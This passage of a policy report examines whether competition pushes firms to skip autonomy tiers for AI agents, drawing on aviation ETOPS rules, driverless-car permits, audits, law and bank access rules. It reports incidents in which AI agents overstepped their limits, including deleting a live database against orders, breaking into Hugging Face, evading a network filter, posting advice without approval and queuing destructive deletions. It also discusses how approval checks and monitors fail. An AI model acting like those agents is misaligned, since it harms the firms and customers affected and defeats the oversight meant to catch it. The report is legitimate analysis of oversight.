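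These descriptions show that the agents work for long periods without supervision, but they don't establish a tier. An agent that works in the background may still wait for consent before it sends an email, and Muse evidently waits for consent before some actions. The important detail is which actions require approval. OpenAI specifies that Codex always needs approval for a connected app's action if the app labels it destructive. A similar rule for personal agents would be better evidence of their safety than the number of hours they can work alone.

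Competition could explain why so many agents were released within a few months, but so could the underlying models all becoming good enough at about the same time. Von Thun notes that agents had gone very quickly from struggling to open links to buying products. Both explanations are probably partly true. The timing alone doesn't show that any vendor dropped an approval step because a rival had.

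Other companies have limited what these agents can reach. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September, and several American banks began restricting agents' access to customer accounts. A vendor can't gain much by giving its agent authority to act on sites that block it.

### What companies did after something went wrong

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on X that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Separating the databases makes it harder for the agent to cause this kind of failure, and is more reliable than asking a tired person to notice a dangerous command.

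An agent with incorrectly set permissions deleted and recreated a live environment at Amazon Web Services, causing an outage that lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report cited by Axios. Amazon blamed the permissions rather than the AI, and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The company restored human approval after a loss, for a dangerous type of access where approvals are fewer and more useful.

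Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its internal agents had posted advice on a company forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Tech Brew instead reported that the agent itself got past four identity checks and exposed the data. Axios's account is probably more reliable because Meta confirmed part of it.

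The Amazon and Meta incidents fit the model poorly because neither company chose its agent's tier. At Amazon the agent got its authority by mistake, and at Meta it apparently acted without the approval it needed. Raising s would still help, since a firm that pays more for accidents will check its agents' permissions more carefully. But some harmful skipping comes from poor administration and would continue even without rivals.

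Vendors' most expensive acts of restraint were pauses in developing their strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

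A second, broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that an agent in training had evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

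OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company withholding authority from an agent because of how it had behaved. OpenAI gave up a major release in a month when Anthropic launched Duet.

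These decisions count against a simple version of the model, in which competitive pressure always overrides caution, but they are consistent with the fuller version. A break-in at a well-known company is easy to notice and to trace to whoever caused it, so OpenAI could expect to bear a much larger share of the harm from another one than a retailer bears when its agent closes the wrong account. OpenAI's restraint was also narrow, since caution about its most capable models did not stop it from selling agents that work unsupervised. It announced dots at the end of September, within days of pausing work on those models.

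Rivals also openly influenced each other to take more care. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. Such matching is expected in the repeated game when firms can see each other's conduct, though promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

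Companies in general showed little sign of slowing down. In a survey of 1,200 security professionals by the software company Ivanti, which Goldman reported in February, 77% were at least somewhat comfortable with letting autonomous systems act without human oversight, and 87% said adopting AI agents was a priority for their teams. Ivanti's chief security officer thought they should be less comfortable. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Companies can use more agents without moving to higher autonomy tiers, but these figures make a broad retreat unlikely.

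### Rivals in the developers' safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required for increasingly powerful models, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. The third version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

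Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

The companies have explicitly written the influence of competitors into their rules. Anthropic's clause closely resembles the result by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Because leads among language models have been short, the clause's condition may seldom apply.

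The best defence of such clauses is that a careful developer who pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead, without making anyone safer. This argument is serious when all firms risk causing the same disaster, but much weaker for ordinary business agents, because a firm can prevent their mistakes whatever its rivals do. Firms that cite the developers' policies to justify skipping tiers in customer service would be relying on an argument that doesn't fit their case.

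The change removed Anthropic's obligation to pause training, but the company could still choose to, and it paused some training six months later. A firm can therefore show more restraint than its written rules require, or less if nobody enforces them.

### Where tiers held and where they gave way

Human approval lasted longest where a mistake would hurt the firm making the choice, or where someone other than the user could insist on it. OpenAI does not allow its own staff to run Codex with full access. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires the sandbox, limits which sites the agent can reach and uses Auto-review for approvals. A leak from an unrestricted agent would expose OpenAI's own secrets, so it would bear nearly all of the harm. It still lets customers turn off both the sandbox and approvals, though it warns them against doing so.

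Anthropic uses auto mode by default internally, and its own examples show why some check is necessary. Anthropic reports that the check stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In another session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Anthropic would have borne most of the losses in both cases.

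Customers also still have to approve some actions. Even with Auto-review on, OpenAI asks the user to approve requests to control an application on her screen. Claude Code starts unattended runs in manual mode and denies any action that would need approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance. A settings file inside a project can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so someone who downloads another person's code doesn't also get that person's permissions.

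Most agents that customers built on Anthropic's models still had some safeguards early in the year. Anthropic studied actions taken through its API, nearly half of them in software engineering. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The true rates of human involvement are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Even so, the figures don't suggest that the market had moved to full autonomy.

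Firms that use coding agents have mostly replaced approvals with automated checks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypass mode, and the check now blocks at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, which also ended its reliance on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. For Gusto's engineers at least, the realistic alternative was often no check at all, so the change probably reduced harm as well as saving time. However, Anthropic chose which customers to present, and would not have included firms with bad experiences.

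Individuals were mainly the ones who dropped approvals without replacing them, as in bypass sessions on ordinary computers and unrestricted use of OpenClaw. Some of this was efficient, since a hobbyist may reasonably risk his own files for fun. It was harmful when the computer held an employer's code or other people's messages. Users in both cases were not reacting to a rival company's autonomy tiers.

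The evidence therefore best supports the part of the model about how much of the harm a firm bears. Firms that would have suffered the damage themselves, or had just seen how it might harm them, usually kept their limits or added new ones. Competition clearly led companies to release agents sooner and developers to weaken their promises about their most powerful models. There is only circumstantial evidence that it made vendors lower their approval requirements, and none of the companies discussed here said it had given an agent more authority because a rival had done so first.

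Companies would have little reason to admit that they skipped autonomy tiers to keep up with competitors. A retailer that raised its AI agent's refund limit for that reason, for example, would not normally announce it. Most developers also share little information about the safety of their agents, according to the *2025 AI Agent Index*.

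## Tiered permission in aviation and self-driving cars

Anthropic and OpenAI could change their agents' approval settings without outside permission. Airlines need a regulator's permission to fly twin-engine planes far out over an ocean, and companies need it to test driverless cars in California. Firms in both industries have wanted to move up the tiers faster than the rules allowed.

### Airliners with two engines

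In 1953, American regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the plane's speed with one engine out. Piston engines then failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a history of the rule and its exceptions.

Jet engines were much more reliable, and in the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted three-engine jets from the 60-minute rule. By the 1980s, the rule was costing airlines money because it still applied to twin-engine jets. A twin-engine Boeing 767 could carry 190 passengers from St Louis to Paris for $30,000, while a 747 could carry 370 for $56,000. The cost per passenger was about the same, but an airline that could sell only 190 seats needed the smaller plane, and the rule kept that plane off the most direct routes.

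When Boeing asked for a change in 1980, FAA head Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. He worried less about an engine failing than about whether the remaining engine could keep the plane flying while also powering its electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems. Boeing proposed adding extra power sources, as well as equipment that could suppress a cargo fire until the plane reached an airport. Helms had reportedly softened his position by the time he left office in January 1984.

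TWA flew the first passenger service under the new scheme on 1 February 1985, with 11 FAA staff on board. The scheme became known as ETOPS, for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. The FAA formally set a 120-minute tier that June and added a 180-minute tier in December 1988.

| Limit | Year of the rule | Highest permitted rate of engine shutdowns in flight | Record normally required |
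|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | None set | None |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 250,000 engine-hours worldwide, and a year's experience by the airline |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | The same, plus a year at 120 minutes |
| 180 minutes for a new Boeing 777 | 1994 | None set | Special tests in place of a service record |

The 250,000 hours applied to a particular combination of plane and engine, and each airline also had to qualify. The FAA could accept fewer hours if the manufacturer offered other good evidence. The current rule, the FAA's *Appendix K*, allows experience with other planes to count, but a significant part must still come from the plane in question.

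Engine shutdowns are a useful measure because they are much more common than crashes and usually harmless. Suppose each engine fails independently at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a flight lasts ten hours and the nearest airport is always three hours away. A twin-engine plane would then lose both engines on about one in 40 million flights. If the shutdown rate were ten times higher, this would happen 100 times as often, on about one in 400,000 flights. The FAA could therefore judge the risk of a very rare disaster by counting shutdowns.

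The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines. In July 1983, an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a conversion error, and both engines stopped. A month later, both engines of a United Airlines 767 overheated from the same kind of nozzle fault, and the crew had to shut them down. Shutdown rates alone were therefore not enough, so ETOPS also set standards for maintenance, crew training and backup systems.

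In 1987, a study that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the agency had no clear statement of how it assessed the risk. According to the study, strong headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, while cargo fire protection might last only a few minutes beyond the 120. The FAA released the study a year later, after the pilots' union filed a freedom of information request.

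### The Boeing 777 and the missing service record

Boeing launched the 777 in October 1990 against two long-range rivals, the three-engine McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the four-engine Airbus A340. The 60-minute rule applied to neither rival, so an airline could fly them across the Pacific as soon as they were delivered. The 777 had two engines, so under the normal rules an airline would have had to wait about two years for 180-minute approval. Pratt & Whitney had already lost a Qantas order to General Electric over such a delay, because its engine had not yet flown enough hours for ETOPS.

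Boeing asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) agreed to this if Boeing met five requirements that together would replace the service record:

- Boeing had to design the engines and related systems to prevent shutdowns, whereas earlier rules required only that a plane could survive one.
- It had to identify what had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier planes and design those causes out.
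- It had to test the fixes, run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and fly a complete plane 1,000 times as an airline would.
- Failures during the flight tests had to be similar in number and type to those on planes that already had 180-minute approval.
- It had to fix every problem that could affect ETOPS safety before approval, and report any that appeared afterwards.

The tests were too short to measure a shutdown rate, so the FAA set no maximum for them. By 1995, the test planes had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even engines that shut down ten times as often as the 180-minute tier allowed would have had a 30% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. The same calculation applies to a refund agent with a short clean record.

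The tests aimed to find design faults. On earlier ETOPS planes, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had occurred within the first 3,000 flights. The FAA also argued that when parts proved less reliable than predicted, the cause was usually a design or manufacturing fault that thorough testing could find, rather than random failure.

One critic replied that no completely new plane and engine had ever been reliable enough from the start for 180-minute approval. The FAA cited the Airbus A320 as a counterexample. Four months after the plane entered service, its engine shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, and it took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the plane had only two shutdowns in its first two years. The early rate was high because the fleet had flown so few hours, and the FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable all along. Two shutdowns are weak evidence for this, but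 they do show that a raw failure rate can be misleading early on.

DeSantis reports that, to get early approval, Boeing built a $370 million laboratory and flew eight 180-minute diversions on a single engine. The programme added nine months to certification, and FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the plane, about three times as many as on any other. Boeing avoided the wait by providing more evidence before the plane entered service, so it did not skip a tier.

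In May 1995, the FAA approved the version with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180 minutes. United began flying it in June but kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots.

The version with General Electric's new GE90 engine had more trouble getting approved. The company had planned for ETOPS approval in September 1995, but Flight International reported that "a succession of incidents and modifications" had delayed the start of the 1,000 test flights. British Airways put the plane into service that November without ETOPS approval, according to GE Aerospace's *GE90 demonstrates reliable performance first 20 months revenue*. The FAA approved it for 180 minutes about a year later than planned, so the tests were more than a formality.

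European regulators in the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) were more cautious and would allow only 120 minutes at first. DeSantis reports that they required 20,000 engine-hours in service before granting 180 minutes to planes with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines, and 50,000 for those with the GE90, which did not derive from an earlier engine. Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes the European limit more simply, as a one-year trial.

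The European rule delayed the 777 much less than the normal American one would have. Ten planes that each fly 2,500 hours a year accumulate 50,000 engine-hours in one year but need five years to reach 250,000. The JAA gave Boeing credit for its tests but still wanted some evidence from ordinary service.

The later safety record doesn't show which regulator was right. In March 2003, a United 777 over the Pacific lost an engine and flew 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. DeSantis found in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the scheme was meant to address. But losing both engines is so unlikely that a noticeably worse engine might well have had the same clean record.

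ETOPS has since become more flexible and broader. By the early 2000s, the fleet's shutdown rate was about 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, half the maximum permitted for 180-minute approval, according to Defense Daily. Airlines can earn that approval either through about a year's experience at each step or by having their procedures validated before service begins, according to a Boeing guide (2018). In 2007, the FAA extended the scheme to passenger planes with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport, with long exemptions for existing models. Until then, Boeing's rivals had avoided the rules because their planes had more than two engines, even though a cargo fire is just as dangerous on a plane with four.

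### California's three stages for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars in three stages. A company first tests with a safety driver who can take over, then tests without one, and finally applies for commercial deployment. Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019) reported that 65 companies had testing permits by December 2019, but only Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, could test without a driver.

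Rules adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers to complete at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. According to Automotive Fleet, manufacturers must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

The distance for light vehicles, 50,000 miles, is short. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles, while American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each road death. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence about serious accidents.

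FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes a draft of California's rules that would also let companies count miles from other states for up to 400,000 of the 500,000 a truck needs. A manufacturer with a long record in Texas would not have to start again, but it would still have to show that its trucks could handle California's roads.

The DMV can also demote a company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension in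 effect moved it back to the first stage.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states within days, although those states had not ordered it to. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The loss of trust evidently did more damage than the California suspension. The case also exposed a weakness in the scheme, because the regulator relied partly on Cruise to explain what its car had done.

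Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. These notices give the DMV some evidence that doesn't come from the companies. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer must respond to a notice within 72 hours, and companies must also report more of their systems' failures.

### Moving to states with lighter rules

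A company that dislikes California's permit stages can test in another state. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they did not count as autonomous because a person was monitoring them. The California DMV cancelled the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

Waymo has operated in both kinds of state. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, well before it could do so in San Francisco. In 2025 it expanded to Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, while continuing to earn permits in California. Because it passed California's stages too, its expansion elsewhere is poor evidence that it was trying to avoid scrutiny.

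Tesla gives a clearer comparison because it started similar services in two states within weeks of each other. In Austin, it began carrying passengers in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody at the wheel, and in January 2026 it began removing the employee from some cars. Tesla kept a person in the driver's seat for its ride service around San Francisco, which started in the summer of 2025, because it had no permit to operate without one. Its technology and competitors were much the same in both places. The permit rules are the most obvious reason for the difference, though Tesla may also have found Austin's roads easier.

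A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless services, but it does not adopt California's stages. States still compete for these companies, and a strict state may lose jobs and testing to a lenient one.

### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

In 2013, Google lent some employees cars that could steer and brake themselves on motorways but needed a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Cameras inside the cars recorded some of the employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google gave up on the product and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

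Supervising a self-driving car gets harder in one respect as the software improves, because the driver has less to do and more reason to trust the car, so he pays less attention. At 56 miles an hour, the car travels about 250 metres in the ten seconds he might need to look up and understand what is happening. If the driver has stopped paying attention, a car that fails once a month could be more dangerous than one that fails every ten minutes and keeps him alert.

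Google decided that ordinary customers would make poor supervisors, so it removed this tier from its product plans but kept it in testing. It continued to use trained drivers whose job was to watch the road, and later applied for permits in the usual way. By this report's definition, Google did not skip a tier, because it still collected the evidence needed for driverless operation.

Professional supervisors can fail too. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

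Approving a software agent's actions one at a time has a similar problem. Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the agent waits for an answer, so a tired approver can take a break and still read the next prompt properly. Supervised driving is more like watching an agent work and interrupting it when something looks wrong, and the interruption often comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

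### How far the same conditions apply to software agents

ETOPS remained effective partly because airlines couldn't choose a more lenient regulator. The FAA and the JAA disagreed about the 777's limit, but a European airline could not simply choose the American one. Car companies had more choice because American states set their own rules. A software agent is even easier to move, since a retailer can run its refund agent on a server almost anywhere. No single authority approves each increase in an agent's autonomy.

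Companies that control something the agent needs come closest to gatekeepers. For example, the American banks that restricted agents' access to customer accounts could demand a record of reliability before they let an agent move money. This requirement would work wherever the agent ran. But banks compete, and a strict bank might lose customers to one that gave their agents access.

Regulators also need failures they can count. An engine shutdown is hard to dispute or hide, because the pilots, mechanics and manufacturer all know about it. An AI agent's mistaken refund may never be noticed, and the retailer usually holds the only logs. Some agent failures are easier to count, such as attempts to use a forbidden tool, reversed payments and data restored from backups. A firm could report these per 1,000 tasks, much as airlines report shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

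Combining such figures is riskier for agents than for engines. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks and an automated approval check misses 10% of harmful actions in tests. If the two fail independently, harm occurs in 0.1% of tasks. But if the check uses a similar model and misses half of the harmful actions this agent attempts, harm occurs in 0.5% of tasks. Two 767s each lost both engines in 1983, which illustrates why firms need to measure how often the agent and the check fail together.

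Approval in aviation also controlled the risky use itself. Boeing could sell a 777 without ETOPS approval, and British Airways flew its GE90 planes for months before they had it, but airlines could not fly unapproved planes on routes beyond the limit. Skipping the tier therefore won no business from rivals on those routes, so g in the model was zero. Anyone who controls an agent's settings can usually raise its tier in seconds. A payment provider could create a more reliable limit by refusing any refund above $500 from the agent's account without a person's approval, even if someone raised the limit in the agent's own settings.

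ETOPS probably faced less pressure because manufacturers had a legal alternative to a service record. Boeing could save its customers up to two years by paying for better tests, so it had less reason to attack the 180-minute tier itself. Firms could offer the same option for a new AI model, replacing months of approvals with replays of old tasks, planted attacks and a limited release. The European compromise may suit agents better than the American approach because it gave credit for the tests but still required a shorter period of real use.

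Agents currently lack the data that made the American version reasonable. The FAA knew that almost all the problems behind earlier shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights. Nobody has published a similar figure for serious agent failures, though a large vendor could start collecting this data from its customers' incidents. The duty to report and fix problems after approval would be easier to copy. A firm could promote an agent early, provided that it returns the agent to the lower tier after any serious failure until the cause is fixed.

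Airlines also had strong financial reasons to want reliable engines. At a seminar in 1991, airline staff estimated that an in-flight engine shutdown cost $850,000 on average, more than a typical plane earned in profit in a year. United even applied ETOPS maintenance practices to its four-engine 747s, which were exempt, and had far fewer shutdowns as a result. A retailer whose agent wrongly closes a customer's account loses much less, so a regulator or bank would have to watch the retailer more closely to make it as careful as an airline.

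## Standards, audits and access rules

A private standard could partly make up for the lack of a regulator for software agents. Auditors would check the tier at which each firm's agents work, and large buyers would buy only from firms that passed. In the model, audits let rivals see whether a firm has skipped tiers, and the buyers' rule reduces g, the business a firm gains by skipping them.

Audit frequency matters most when firms bear little of the harm. Suppose each retailer bears only 1% of the harm and values next year's profit at 90% of this year's. The threat that the other will follow then deters each retailer from skipping tiers only if the other would find out within about 15 weeks. A quarterly check would be frequent enough, but a yearly one would not.

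### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a private company would issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

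Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment, and a change to any of these could void it. If the refund agent gained a tool for editing the customer database, its developer would have to apply again, although a minor update might get a quicker review.

It is hard to prove that an agent never exceeds its level. An agent that asks for approval only because its prompt tells it to may sometimes act without asking. Showing that this happens in fewer than one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The issuer can verify the limit much more easily if separate software holds every large refund until a person accepts it, because the issuer can then inspect that software. But the retailer could change the setting the day after the inspection, so the issuer would also need to check it regularly.

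A certificate also can't show that anyone reads the agent's requests. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a level 4 agent that needs a simple approval first, and conclude that the two carry similar risks. They use the example to criticise safety tests that record only whether an agent succeeds alone, but it also shows a limit of their certificates, since a retailer could hold a valid level 4 certificate while its approver approves every request without reading it.

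### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure an agent's dispositions directly. They divide agency into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking; and
- goal persistence, or how hard it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

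Their method would use probes, simple formulas fitted to the model's internal activity, to estimate each part. Engineers would set a target between −1 and 1, and software would repeatedly adjust the model's internal state h to

h + αv,

where v is the direction associated with, say, independence, and α is the size of the push. A second probe would measure the result, and the software would change α until the reading matched the target. Earlier researchers had used similar probes to read and alter a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and income group.

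Regulators could require tests before deployment, set different autonomy limits for different industries and ban agents above an absolute ceiling. An agent that helps run a power grid, for example, might be allowed high persistence but little independence.

Boddy and Joseph have not built these probes for agency, and they acknowledge that the approach needs empirical validation. Even if it works, it will measure how an agent tends to behave, whereas a tier defines what the agent is allowed to do. A refund agent with a low independence score could still pay out $10,000 by mistake if its account had no limit. The probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which a retailer renting a closed model doesn't have. The method could help a vendor test its models, but it is a poor basis for checking whether a deployer has kept its tiers.

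### AIUC-1 and the public standards

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes it as a list of controls backed by independent audits and repeated adversarial testing. According to Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard, it covers tests for unauthorised tool calls, human review of flagged outputs and formal approval processes with a named owner. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that firms should log the agent's actions where they are permitted to.

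According to these auditors and advisers, AIUC-1 requires documented oversight but does not prescribe autonomy tiers. A retailer could apparently let its agent pay refunds of any size and still pass the audit. But the test for unauthorised tool calls is useful because it checks whether the agent stays within whatever limits the retailer has set.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has suggested evidence that would reveal much more about a tier. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it writes that an evidence package for a high-risk system might include the agent's approved operating limits, its tools and permissions, and the points at which a person must approve an action. A buyer who saw this package could tell that a retailer had raised its agent's refund limit from $500 to $5,000, even if the retailer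 still called the agent "human-approved".

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest. In the example with s at 1%, a buyer who did so would learn of a change soon enough to deter it, if the retest covered the agent's permissions.

Public bodies have been similarly reluctant to prescribe tiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. Its early work concerned security, including how to verify an agent's identity and control its access, rather than how much authority an agent should have. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have published more specific guidelines. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that these would make oversight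 stricter as agents gain more agency.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, comes closer to a tiered scheme. It advises firms to restrict what an agent can access, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval and check that the oversight still works. But it is voluntary, and each firm chooses its own approval points.

A good reason to leave that choice to firms is that the right tier for a $60 refund is wrong for closing an account. A uniform rule would prevent firms from skipping tiers in many cases where doing so is efficient. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls for more prescriptive standards for agents and a system for accrediting auditors. AIUC, which led the report, would gain from wider use of standards. Insurers could also use the standards to judge risk.

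A standard could instead require each firm to publish its autonomy tiers and its rule for moving an agent to a higher one, and have auditors check that the firm follows them. Customers would then know if a firm skipped tiers, but each firm could still set its own limits, including declaring full autonomy from the first day.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The developer must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively, with measures suited to its risk, autonomy and setting. Where appropriate, that person must be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop the system. The person must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust such systems too much.

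Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It wouldn't stop a lender from letting an agent decide on loans alone if an employee could monitor and reverse its decisions. A level 5 agent would be harder to justify, because its user can only read the logs or switch it off. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package that entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A firm that wants to avoid the oversight rules therefore has some reason to deploy early, although replacing the agent's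 model later might end the exemption.

California has focused on AI certifiers and auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI systems. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct. Neither version set an autonomy tier for any agent, but both could have made a certificate more credible. The governor signed amended versions of both bills in September 2026.

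The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is not legally enforceable. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord could make the signatories easier to observe if their auditors publish their findings. But it doesn't bar a company that breaks its promise from any market, or bind the thousands of firms that deploy agents without building their own models.

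### Banks that block outside agents

Several American banks imposed stricter limits in October 2026 than any of these standards require. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* describe the new policies.

| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What agents can still do |
|---|---|---|
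| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in as the customer or act in the account | Read data such as balances through approved connections |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Read limited data through approved connections |
| Bank of America | May not move money | Read balances through approved connections |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including those that try to move money | Will be able to read some data through connections now in development |
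| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but the customer takes the risk under terms effective from 24 November | Whatever the customer allows, unless the bank restricts it |

The banks have a strong safety argument. The National Law Review explains that an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. It has all her permissions and leaves no separate record of its actions. A customer who only wants the agent to check her balance therefore also gives it the power to empty the account. In effect, sharing the password moves the agent straight to the top tier, while a read-only connection gives it the lower tier she wanted.

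There is less evidence of actual harm. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes an Axios reporter who found most of the agents were following their users' instructions. A few apparently acted without approval, for instance by calling a bank with a complaint the customer knew nothing about. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected to calling these agents cyberattacks and said banks should support them, but he also suggested read-only access as a compromise and said full access needed a careful approach.

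Banks also stand to lose a lot of money if agents move customers' deposits. Current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in a current account earns about $10 a year and could earn at least $330 if an agent moved the money. One estimate cited by The National Law Review put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Investors' concern about this threat put bank shares under pressure in September when Meta's agent Muse topped the download charts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

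JPMorgan is also testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves their money to earn more interest. The bank evidently thinks software can do this safely. It can test and control its own tool far better than an outside agent, which partly justifies treating the two differently. But the policy also lets JPMorgan offer the service while keeping competitors out.

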